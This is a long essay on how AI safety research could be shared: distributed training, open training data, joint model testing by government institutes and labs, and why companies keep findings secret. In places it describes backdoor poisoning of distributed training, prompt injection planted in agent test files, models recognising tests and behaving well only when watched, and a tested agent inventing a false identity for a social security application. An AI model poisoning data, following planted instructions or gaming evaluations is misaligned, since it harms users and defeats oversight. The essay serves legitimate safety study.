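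DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, gets round this by letting each site work alone for a while. At the start of round t, all k sites hold the same weights, θ(t−1). Each site trains on its own text for H steps, typically 500, and ends up with its own weights, θᵢ(t). The sites then average how far they moved:

Δ(t) = (1/k) × Σᵢ [θ(t−1) − θᵢ(t)]

An outer step uses this average to update the common model:

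m(t) = μ × m(t−1) + Δ(t)

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − η × [Δ(t) + μ × m(t)]

Here m is a running memory of earlier rounds, μ sets how long that memory lasts, and η sets the step size. If μ is 0 and η is 1, the new model is the average of the sites' models. DiLoCo reports better results with μ at 0.9 and η at 0.7, which moves the model further in directions that are consistent across several rounds.

With 500 steps of ten seconds each, a round of computing takes 83 minutes and the exchange a little over five, so the chips are idle only about 6% of the time. Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 would halve the idle time. For a model the size of Marin's largest, each exchange would move about 1.1 terabytes each way, which would take nearly two and a half hours in each direction on the same connection. Supercomputing centres usually have much faster links, but each site still needs enough chips to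 train the whole model by itself.

The company Prime Intellect used this approach in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model of 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens across three continents. It reported that the chips were busy 83–96% of the time. Only approved participants could join. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model seven times as large that anyone could help train over an ordinary internet connection. This model performed about as well as models of similar size trained in single data centres, but one of these, Meta's Llama 2, was by then more than two and a half years old, and the models were trained on different data.

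*Agora* (2026) used another method, which gives each participant only one slice of the model's layers. Over 40 days, 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. They processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s would have. By the formula, the run was equivalent to about 18,000 GPU-hours on H100s, which is slightly less than one of Tice and colleagues' models took and which Isambard-AI could have done in a few hours.

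Distributed training is rarely the cheapest choice for a government with a supercomputer. It makes more sense when no single machine is large enough, or when a country will pay for chips only if they stay within its borders. Even then, the gain is limited. If JUPITER, Isambard-AI and the 2024 version of NAIRR lost the same share of their computing power as Agora did, their combined 290 million GPU-hours a year would be equivalent to about 180 million, half of what it took to train Grok 4. They would probably lose less because they have better connections, though they also run different software.

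Google has kept working on the method for its own use. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) deals with keeping a distributed training run going when parts of it fail. This would be useful to a consortium whose members stop their machines for maintenance at different times.

Reinforcement learning may be easier to spread across sites than pre-training. Morrison and colleagues found that generating the model's attempts at tasks took 87% of the energy in the last stages of training the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, and that the chips updating the model spent about three-quarters of the time waiting. Distant sites can generate attempts separately and send back only the text, which is tiny compared with a set of weights, though they need regular copies of the model. Prime Intellect tried this in 2025 with a 32-billion-parameter model,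 INTELLECT-2.

### Partners who don't trust each other

A site that trains alone for 500 steps could skip the work and send made-up numbers, or add poisoned documents to its text, and the other sites would see only a change in the weights. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor. The organisers can test each site's contribution on text they have kept back, which should catch made-up numbers and most skipped work. It won't catch a good backdoor, because the test text is unlikely to contain the trigger. Repeating part of a site's work on another machine would be a stronger check, but it takes extra computing, and the organisers would have to see the site's data.

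An approved list of members is the obvious protection, and a consortium of governments would have one anyway, but the list helps less if some members are rivals.

Partners also have to consider who ends up with the weights. Under DiLoCo, every site has a full copy of the model at every round, so a country could leave with it at any time. With Agora's method, each participant only ever holds a slice of the model. This is the closest AI equivalent to how partners in the International Space Station depend on each other. The protection lasts only during training, because somebody has to assemble the model to use it. Several partners could also secretly combine their slices.

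This approach also has a drawback for safety. Some proposals for regulating AI depend on governments finding large training runs by watching large data centres. Better methods for training across many small sites would make such runs harder to find. Distributed training runs so far have been much too small to worry a regulator, but if a public project improved the method, anyone could use the improvements.

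### Safety findings that needed open data

The strongest case for all this work is the research done on models whose data researchers can read. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, used Olmo 3 to investigate preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the better one. Ai2 reports that this training made Olmo generally more capable, but also more willing to help with harmful requests, for example when someone presented them as fiction.

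Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the "better" answer went along with a harmful request and the worse one discouraged it. The researchers could find those pairs because Ai2 had published them, and could then test changes to the data against Ai2's own checkpoints. Their method also showed that Olmo had become more likely to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change nobody would have thought to test for. This change is harmless, but a developer who tests only for known problems would miss a dangerous one that was equally unexpected.

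If Goodfire had used a model with open weights but no open training data, it could have measured the rise in harmful answers but not found the training examples that caused it. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which describes an academic project to build search models from scratch, argues more generally that researchers who have the training data can remove some of it, train again and see what changes. *Deep Ignorance* used this method to study filtered data, and Tice and colleagues used it to show that good examples in the training text made a model behave better.

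Researchers can also use open data to discover that a result was misleading. Some models improve at mathematics about as much when rewarded at random as when rewarded for correct answers. Ettinger and colleagues suggest this is probably because the models had already seen the test problems during training. Nobody could rule this out for a model with secret training data, so Ai2 released a version of Olmo 3 for reinforcement learning research, along with its data, after removing the test problems from that data. Any safety study that claims reinforcement learning taught a model something bad needs the same check.

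Ai2 lists other outside work on its models, including studies of gaps in their medical knowledge and of where their reasoning comes from, but it naturally picks the successes. Plenty of good safety research doesn't need open data, including most of the work on emergent misalignment, which started with models whose training text was secret.

### What they can't show about frontier models

A fault in Olmo's preference data shows how such a fault can arise, but not whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's data has the same one. The two companies could run Goodfire's method on their own data, but only they would know the result.

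Model size is another limit, though less so than before. Schreiber and Goldstein saw emergent misalignment in both runs only in models with 235 and 671 billion parameters. Researchers had no fully open model in that range until November 2026, but now they have Marin's, with 535 billion parameters. If it shows the effect, they could look for the part of the training text that makes it possible, which they couldn't do with the other two models. Marin's model has only been pre-trained so far, so they may have to do some post-training first.

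Even this model used only about a two-hundredth of the computing that went into Grok 4, which is no longer at the frontier. *Project Greenhouse* concedes that an academic group can't realistically compete with an industry laboratory across the board, and its own models were built with a single server of eight H100s. The behaviours that worry safety researchers most, such as hiding intentions from a tester or working towards a goal over many hours, seem to need skills that small or lightly trained models lack. If a fully open model shows no sign of deceiving its testers, it may simply not be capable enough to try.

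## Running the same test in many places

OpenAI and Anthropic could agree on a method for searching their training data for faults like the one Goodfire found in Olmo's, run the search separately and publish the results side by side. Climate scientists have worked in much the same way since 1995. Research centres run a common set of experiments on their own models and computers, then compare the results.

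### What climate scientists do

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) belongs to the World Climate Research Programme. A panel of scientists sets the core experiments. Specialist groups propose optional experiments, such as those on clouds or ice sheets, and each modelling centre decides which of these to run.

In CMIP's sixth phase, every model had to complete four core runs: a steady pre-industrial climate, recent decades with measured sea temperatures, a 1% annual rise in carbon dioxide, and a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. Centres also had to simulate the years 1850 to 2014, so that anyone could check a model against weather records. A small centre could stop there and still have results comparable with everyone else's.

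All the centres save their output in one file format with agreed names and units, so a researcher can use the same program to analyse output from dozens of models. The Earth System Grid Federation, a network of servers in several countries with a shared catalogue, stores the data. Data from the fifth phase took up about 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes), and data from the sixth took up more than 20.

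The models often disagree, and climate scientists learn from the differences. In the sixth phase, the models' estimates of the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C, compared with 2.1 to 4.7°C in the previous phase. Every model was run with the same increase in carbon dioxide, so the spread came from the models themselves, and researchers traced much of it to clouds. Publishing only an average would have hidden these differences. Agreement between models is harder to interpret, because many centres borrow code from one another and may share mistakes.

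CMIP costs little to coordinate, but it has no central budget for the experiments. Each centre pays for its own computing, and a few groups, often on short-term grants, prepare the shared inputs, such as records of past emissions. Centres are now working on the seventh phase, starting with a smaller "fast track" of runs for the next UN climate assessment. In December 2025 the White House announced a plan to break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, which maintains one of the most widely used models. If that centre's contribution were lost, CMIP could not require anyone else to replace it.

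The closest AI equivalent would be a short list of tests that every developer ran on each new model and reported in the same form. In most joint AI exercises so far, several teams have instead tested the same model. If their scores differ, the model can't be the cause, so the difference shows how far to trust the test.

### The government institutes' joint tests

Government AI safety institutes formed an international network in November 2024. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) by the British member, the AI Security Institute. The network ran a pilot in 2024 and published two larger exercises in 2025, one on languages and a two-part exercise on agents, which are models that use tools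 to carry out tasks.

| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models tested | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public tests of maths, reading and languages |
| Languages | Singapore, with repeats by Japan and Australia | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages |
| Agents: fraud and leaks | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | One closed and one open-weight model, both unnamed | 156 tasks in each of nine languages |
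| Agents: hacking | UK, EU and Australia | Two unnamed open models | 119 tasks, ten attempts each |

The pilot was the simplest, and it gives the clearest picture of what happens when three competent teams run the same test. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives these scores:

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
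|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, % correct | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension, out of 100 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The teams compared code to explain the gap in maths and found that they had extracted the model's final answers differently and allowed it different amounts of text for its reasoning. Once they fixed these faults, the scores nearly matched. The gap in reading came from how the teams chose to instruct the model. The American team had it reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. None of the three reading scores is wrong, but a government that saw only the British score would have rated the model almost ten points lower than a government that saw only the American score.

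### Translation and tasks

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts to test whether two models' safeguards worked outside English. The safeguards mostly worked, with results within about 10–15% of the English ones for both models. They were weakest against jailbreaks and strongest against requests to violate intellectual property.

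Translation changed the test, though. For instance, an English name left in a Japanese prompt gives the model a mix of languages that few real users would write. Models also sometimes answered in gibberish, especially in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, and when the question is dangerous, such an answer is hard to mark as safe or unsafe.

The exercise on agents had the same difficulty with computer code. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 simulated tools. If a translator changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the mismatch alone could make the agent fail. Some tasks openly asked for help with a crime. Others were innocent requests that led the agent to a file or web page containing a malicious instruction, or that made it easy for the agent to do something careless, such as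 posting a password.

The larger, closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight one passed 23%. These pass rates reflect more than safety, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or, in some tasks, if it couldn't use the tools. In Farsi, both agents often began a harmful task but finished only part of it, while in English they completed it. The Canadian team concluded that the agents were less able in Farsi, not safer, and expected them to become more dangerous as their Farsi improved.

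### Models as judges

The institutes had people mark the answers, but also tried other models as judges, because two agents working on 156 tasks in nine languages produce about 2,800 records for people to read. One judge disagreed with the human markers on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. Both were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin they were stricter than people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the largest gaps between judge and human in the earlier language exercise were in Japanese and Telugu.

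Human markers also disagreed, for example about whether sending a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name is a leak. The same agent could therefore be rated safe in one country's results and unsafe in another's. The Canadian team's chapter gives the closed model's pass rate in English as 57%, and the French team's gives it as 60%.

Even with perfect marking, 156 tasks are too few for fine comparisons. If a model passes a share p of n tasks, the standard error of that share is:

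standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

A pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the 95% range is about 8 points either way. The closed model passed 57% of tasks in English and 47% in Farsi, and with margins this wide the difference could be due to chance. Comparing the two languages task by task would be more precise, but each result comes from a single run. To get within 2 points either way, the institutes would need about 2,400 tasks per language, and people would have to mark about 43,000 records.

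A judge model could mark them all and people could check a sample. The network's guidance suggests correcting the judge's score in this way, with a method called prediction-powered inference:

corrected pass rate = judge's average on all tasks + average of (human mark − judge's mark) on the sample

Suppose a judge wrongly passes 30% of the failures and wrongly fails 10% of the passes, so that it disagrees with human markers on about a fifth of tasks. If the true pass rate were 46%, the measured pass rate would be 58%. With 2,400 tasks and a human-marked sample of 300, correcting for the judge's mistakes removes the error on average, but leaves an uncertainty of about 5.4 points either way. Using the 300 human marks alone would leave 5.6 points. A judge this unreliable therefore saves almost no human work, and better judges would help more than extra tasks.

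### What the hacking tests found

The hacking part of the exercise was more like a laboratory experiment. The institutes first ran a baseline with the same settings, then each changed something different, such as the instructions, the tools or the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. They used two public collections of security puzzles, Cybench and Intercode.

The choice of puzzles mattered most. In one set of runs, the better model solved 67.5% of Intercode's tasks and 10.5% of Cybench's. Changing the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect overall, and doubling the amount of text a model could use hardly helped. These small effects are reassuring for anyone comparing results from different teams, but both models were fairly weak, and a stronger one might make better use of extra text.

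In the detailed results, Model E did worse as the temperature rose. Its average score on Intercode fell by 39% between the lowest setting and the highest, while Model F's barely changed. (The closing summary swaps the two models by mistake.) The institutes had matched the temperature, but the two models still ran under different conditions, because only Model F used two other settings that stop a model from choosing very unlikely words.

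Faults in the test caused some of the failures. One puzzle told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was "encrypt.py", and this alone spoiled four of ten attempts. Signs of faulty software or missing files appeared in the records of 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. The agents could have worked around most of these problems, but the scores probably understate what they could do. Anyone who saw only the scores would have missed these problems, which is a good reason for teams to exchange full transcripts.

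These exercises needed little computing. One full set of attempts could use at most about 3 billion tokens, which for a model with 70 billion parameters would take about 1,100 GPU-hours at the rates used earlier, or $1,700–3,400. The people cost far more, since the exercise on agents had 70 listed contributors.

### Sharing out a training experiment

Teams could use the same approach for experiments that require training. Five university groups could each repeat Tice and colleagues' comparison once, training one set of four models. They would have to use exactly the same training text but could keep their own chips and code. If the good examples helped in all five places, the result would be much harder to dismiss as an accident of one team's set-up.

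The groups would also need to register their plans in advance, as the institutes discussed doing after the pilot, and publish whatever they found.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results on the same day in August. OpenAI studied Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic studied GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

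OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own tests, so this wasn't strictly a coordinated experiment. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in its tests of factual accuracy. They made fewer false statements as a result, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and weapons. It judged that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models on most tests. All models except o3 sometimes flattered users or went along with their delusions.

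Anthropic and OpenAI both published findings that were unflattering to themselves, even though each had a reason to make its competitor look bad. A less obvious bias probably mattered more. Each company had developed its tests while working on its own models, so it had already had a chance to train away some of the faults those tests detect. Running both companies' tests on both companies' models, with the same instructions, would have made it easier to tell whether a model did badly because it was faulty or because the test was unfamiliar.

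A later attempt at mutual testing by OpenAI and Anthropic failed. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that they came close to an agreement, and Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, adds that it collapsed after reaching the contracts stage. The same companies completed a voluntary exercise in 2025, so Ehsan's view that the failure shows a trap no voluntary agreement can escape seems too strong. But an arrangement they must renegotiate each time will not produce a regular series of results.

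### Repeating a test a year later

CMIP lets researchers compare one generation of models with the next. This is harder in AI, partly because companies replace their models so quickly. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 when the results of the 2025 exchange came out. Once a company withdraws a closed model, nobody outside the company can repeat a test on it. Anyone can still download Llama 3.1 405B and repeat the pilot, but outsiders can't repeat the exercise on agents, even on its open models, because the institutes didn't name them. The institutes wanted readers to concentrate on methods, and perhaps also to avoid embarrassing the developers, but withholding the names worked against the project's aim of reproducibility.

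Even a model that seems unchanged may behave differently. A hosting company can compress the weights to save money or change how much text the model can take in, and answers can vary slightly even at a temperature of zero. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first guidance for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends recording the model's version, the host, the code and every setting, and keeping complete logs. It also recommends a small trial run to check whether the scores are close to published ones. The trial run would probably catch a badly damaged copy, but not a slightly worse one.

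Publishing a test can also ruin it, because its questions may end up in models' training data. The institutes put the prompts from their language exercise on a public website so that others could use them. Climate modellers have a milder version of this problem. They adjust their models to match past temperatures, so they have to be careful about counting the match as a success. The network's guidance recommends keeping some questions or answers private. It also advises testers to adjust their instructions on one set of questions and report scores on another that they haven't looked at.

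Private questions make it harder for other teams to check the work. Google DeepMind has tried to get around this by running tests in cryptographically secure environments, as Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. In principle, a developer could then submit a model without seeing the questions, and the tester could score it without receiving the weights. If this works at scale, several institutes could use one secret test for years.

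No such remedy exists for models that recognise a test. In the exercise on agents, one model created a false identity and used it to apply for an American social security number, while remarking that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. The institutes counted at least two such cases in English for one model and five for the other, and blamed many of them on unrealistic tools. More realistic tools would help, and under the guidance, testers should report any such remarks. But a model may recognise a test without saying so, and the network says that measuring this is still an open problem. Running the same test in ten countries doesn't help, because a model that behaves well only when tested would behave well in all ten.

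The guidance doesn't cover agents in detail, and it doesn't cover tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do. Safety researchers care a great deal about both topics. The network has said it will work on agents next.

### When governments change direction

The institutes depend on governments, whose priorities have shifted since 2024. Britain and the United States both dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, and the network did the same that December, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). Britain now coordinates the network. The new name fits the network's earlier work, which was mostly on improving measurement, but it also makes it easier for members to leave out unwelcome questions about risk.

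The United States helped lead the pilot but didn't participate in either 2025 exercise, although the hacking tests used American software. It is still in the network, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) hosted a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, said the centre would keep advocating for American interests in the network. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has also done more than 40 evaluations on its own, some of unreleased models, with an emphasis on national security.

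Institutes can test a company's model together only if they have access to it at the same time, regardless of what they may share about it afterwards. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays a Politico report that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their new models to British testers until American officials had reviewed them. If this becomes routine, the institutes will find it easiest to coordinate on models that are already public, and any fault they find will be in a model people are already using.

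On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration that comes closer to CMIP's approach. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they agree to develop common methods for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, as well as Britain, France, Canada and Japan, but not the United States, Google or Meta. The declaration sets no deadline and names no tests that every signatory must run. CMIP's required runs make its models comparable, so the signatories would do well to agree on a few required tests before they settle the format.

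## Why companies and governments keep models and findings secret

The promise to publish findings in the Paris Declaration covers only non-sensitive ones, so its value depends on what each company and government that signed considers sensitive. They keep secrets for several reasons, and addressing one may not address the others. For example, better protection against theft would not persuade a company to reveal how it trains its models.

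### What each reason keeps back

| Reason | What stays secret | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial advantage | Training methods, choice of data, amount of computing, full reasoning records | A law that requires the same disclosure from every developer |
| Theft | Weights, and details of how a company guards them | Ways to study a model without copying it |
| Misuse | Tests for dangerous abilities, newly found weaknesses in widely used software | A delay while defenders make repairs |
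| Legal exposure | Sources of training data, incidents, plans that competitors might discuss | Settled copyright law and official guidance on cooperation |
| National security | Unreleased models, results on hacking and weapons | Agreements between governments |

The simplest reason for secrecy is the risk of theft. Training a very large model can take thousands of chips several months, but its weights would fit on a single disk that a thief could carry in a pocket. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that a rival state could use stolen weights to catch up with the leading companies, and that leaks to criminals or terrorists would raise the risk of misuse.

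Reasoning records are the text a model writes while working out an answer. Safety researchers want them because they may include statements that the model has recognised a test or plans to cheat. Competitors also want them, as excellent material for training their own models. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning, partly for competitive reasons.

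Companies are more willing to publish incidents when a customer was at fault than when their own model or staff were. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes a September 2026 report by Anthropic on misuse it had disrupted, including a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Anthropic publishes such reports partly to help governments and rival developers spot similar activity, but the reports also make the company look vigilant. A report on its own model's misbehaviour or a mistake by its staff could bring lawsuits. Allison-Hope and Wallace want companies to decide first whom a disclosure is for. That might help here, because a regulator could receive the full record of an incident while the public got a summary.

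### How much companies disclose

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have measured how secretive AI companies are. The latest edition of their index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 items of information. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into a company's main model, such as data and chips, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use and effects. The researchers asked 23 companies to submit a report. Seven did, and the researchers gathered public information on six others, partly with an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand.

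| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Share of contacted companies that submitted a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Team used public information |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 74% |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 30% |

IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

The fall in the average score since 2024 overstates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the items, made several of them harder to satisfy, and added four companies with low scores: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney. Without these four, the 2025 average would be about 49, and the fall would be roughly half as large. Companies that wrote their own reports also scored higher, so a low score partly reflects a company's unwillingness to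 write one.

Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed how much computing it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. The stricter items probably don't explain drops that large, since Amazon's score fell by only two points.

Companies disclose least about their training data, their training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Copyright is one likely reason they keep training data secret. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. A company that lists its sources may give evidence to future plaintiffs. No company adequately reports how much its training data overlap with the tests it publishes scores on, so outsiders can't tell which scores come from questions a model had already seen.

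Publishing weights doesn't make a company open about anything else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released the weights of their main models and averaged 30, while the two other open-weight developers, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81. A safety researcher can do a lot with DeepSeek's weights, but can't trace a fault to the training text the way Goodfire did with Olmo.

Secrecy about computing power is harder to justify than secrecy about data, because a single number reveals little about how a company built its model. Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he wants the company "to really overcommunicate and be extremely transparent", and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made a similar statement. She suggests they start by publishing the computing power used to train each model. Anyone planning a shared laboratory could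 then price a frontier experiment without relying on estimates.

### How much safety research stays inside

The index covers products and company practices but includes little about safety findings. People outside the companies can't count the unpublished safety research, so they don't know what share is published.

Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from leading companies and universities for *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, and found that 1,178 of them, about one in eight, dealt with safety and reliability. Another version of the study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), shows that other researchers cite safety papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind far more than those from the leading universities. The field therefore depends heavily on what a few companies choose to release, and Strauss and colleagues think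 these companies increasingly keep findings to themselves.

*How much of AI labs' research is safety?*, a count from January 2026, shows safety making up a shrinking share of Anthropic's publications and a slightly growing share of Google DeepMind's. These trends are weak evidence about secrecy. Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as before but writing more about its products. DeepMind's share has risen, yet according to second-hand reports its safety researchers find it harder to get permission to publish.

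The most direct evidence comes from current and former employees. *On closed-door AI safety research* draws on several of their accounts and concludes with confidence that companies hold back some safety work, but it is much less confident about why. Possible reasons are that writing a paper takes time, that some results would embarrass the company, and that others would help competitors. For instance, methods for supervising models on tasks that people can't easily check also make the models more useful. The post compares this with self-driving cars, where companies have been reluctant to share crash data for competitive reasons.

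If findings go unpublished mainly because papers take time to write, a shared repository could help by accepting rough results that no journal would print, but it would not address embarrassment or competition. The discussion of the post includes a suggestion that an intermediary judge which details a company could safely release. The intermediary would need to see the work first, so the companies would have to choose someone they all trusted.

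### Distillation, cryptography and chips

Three events in the last months of 2026 gave companies and governments new reasons to hold things back.

On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (The Next Web, September 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026). One unnamed American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one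 factor among several.

All of these people have an interest in the answer, and the published evidence doesn't settle it. The consequences for safety research are similar either way. A company worried about distillation will hide its models' reasoning and watch for customers who send large numbers of prompts and save the answers. Researchers testing a model for rare behaviours do the same, so they may need an exemption to run a large study.

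In the second event, OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography now in use and told the US government. *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (Digg, December 2026) relayed a report that the National Security Agency wanted the two companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) announced no pause, but they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

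*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (December 2026), argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because no one can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If another laboratory finds the same weakness a few months later, a pause will only have deprived defenders of those months. I find this a persuasive argument for continuing the research. It is a weaker argument for publishing everything at once, since banks and governments may need years to replace a weakened system, and an attacker who reads the paper needs much less time.

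Anthropic treated another discovery differently. On 30 November it published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, November 2026) found that the new attack does not break the American standards. A blanket rule for or against publication would have got one of the two cases wrong. A body deciding case by case would need experts in each dangerous field, and many fields have fewer people who can judge a result than cryptography does.

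The third event was an American rule, effective 19 November, that requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, November 2026). Chinese developers had been able to use Nvidia's chips abroad without importing them. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. Moonshot makes some of the best open-weight models, so safety researchers elsewhere would get new models to study less often.

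Rules like this one give the United States a say over who can use a shared machine, even if it is not a member of the project. Most large public AI machines in Europe run on Nvidia chips. If a joint laboratory there gave a Chinese company a large block of time, it would probably need American permission for its chips. The rule names companies, so a Chinese university might not be affected, but a cautious operator would ask a lawyer first. A coordinated experiment avoids this problem because each team uses chips in its own country.

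### What rival states could do together

Governments have worked with rivals on dangerous technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that this was possible because both sides gained from preventing accidents and the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing anything about the weapons. The two countries later jointly tested methods for verifying limits on nuclear tests.

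Chinese and American researchers already work together on AI safety. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often co-wrote AI safety papers with Americans, although most American papers have no foreign co-author. The two governments have cooperated much less, though they agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Bucknall and colleagues ask whether any proposed cooperation could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose other secrets (such as weak points in a power grid), or give a partner a chance to do harm (for example, by hiding a backdoor in jointly written software). They apply these questions to four areas of work and judge cooperation to be easier in the first two areas in the table.

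| Area | What limits the risk | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification of claims about AI systems | Partners can restrict checks to facts they already know | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or a partner builds in a way to cheat |
| Protocols and good practice | Partners write down what they all know | A country promotes standards that favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure, such as software and computing | All partners get the same tools | A partner uses the chips to build something harmful |
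| Evaluations | Testing measures a model without improving it | Techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities also make it more capable |

The group ranked the work by its own judgement of the risks and did not try to compare the benefits. This omission matters, since the safest work on the list is often safe because it produces little new knowledge. Most of what people mean by a large shared experiment, such as training models or testing the strongest ones, falls into the two harder areas.

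An international research cluster is also among the harder options, but Bucknall and colleagues still argue for it. Countries that want to study very large models together may need to own the computers jointly, and they could also use the cluster to test ways of verifying what a machine is running. If partners could prove this to each other on jointly owned machines, they might later trust the same equipment in data centres that belong to only one of them. Bucknall and colleagues add that a partner building something dangerous would be easier to catch on a shared system than on its own computers.

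The argument about catching cheats is weaker than it sounds, because a partner with bad intentions would learn what it could on the shared machine and do the dangerous work elsewhere. The argument about verification is better, and a few hundred chips, rather than a frontier-scale cluster, would be enough to find out whether engineers from rival countries can agree on what a machine has been doing. Many evaluations are also less sensitive than the ranking implies. Testing whether models give biased or false answers reveals no military secrets, and the institutes' work in ten languages shows why partners abroad are useful for it.

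### What competition law allows

Companies in the same country face a different obstacle, since laws against cartels restrict what competitors can agree on. In the United States, courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without considering their benefits. They judge most others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, concludes that most joint safety work, including testing each other's models and sharing incident reports, would probably pass this second kind of test. An agreement to pause development is much riskier, because the companies would be promising one another to limit output. A company doesn't break competition law if it pauses independently or because a statute requires it.

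Uncertainty about competition law may deter companies even from lawful cooperation. In December 2024, the American authorities withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Private companies and individuals can also sue, even if the authorities do not object. Anthropic has asked regulators to say what kinds of safety coordination they permit.

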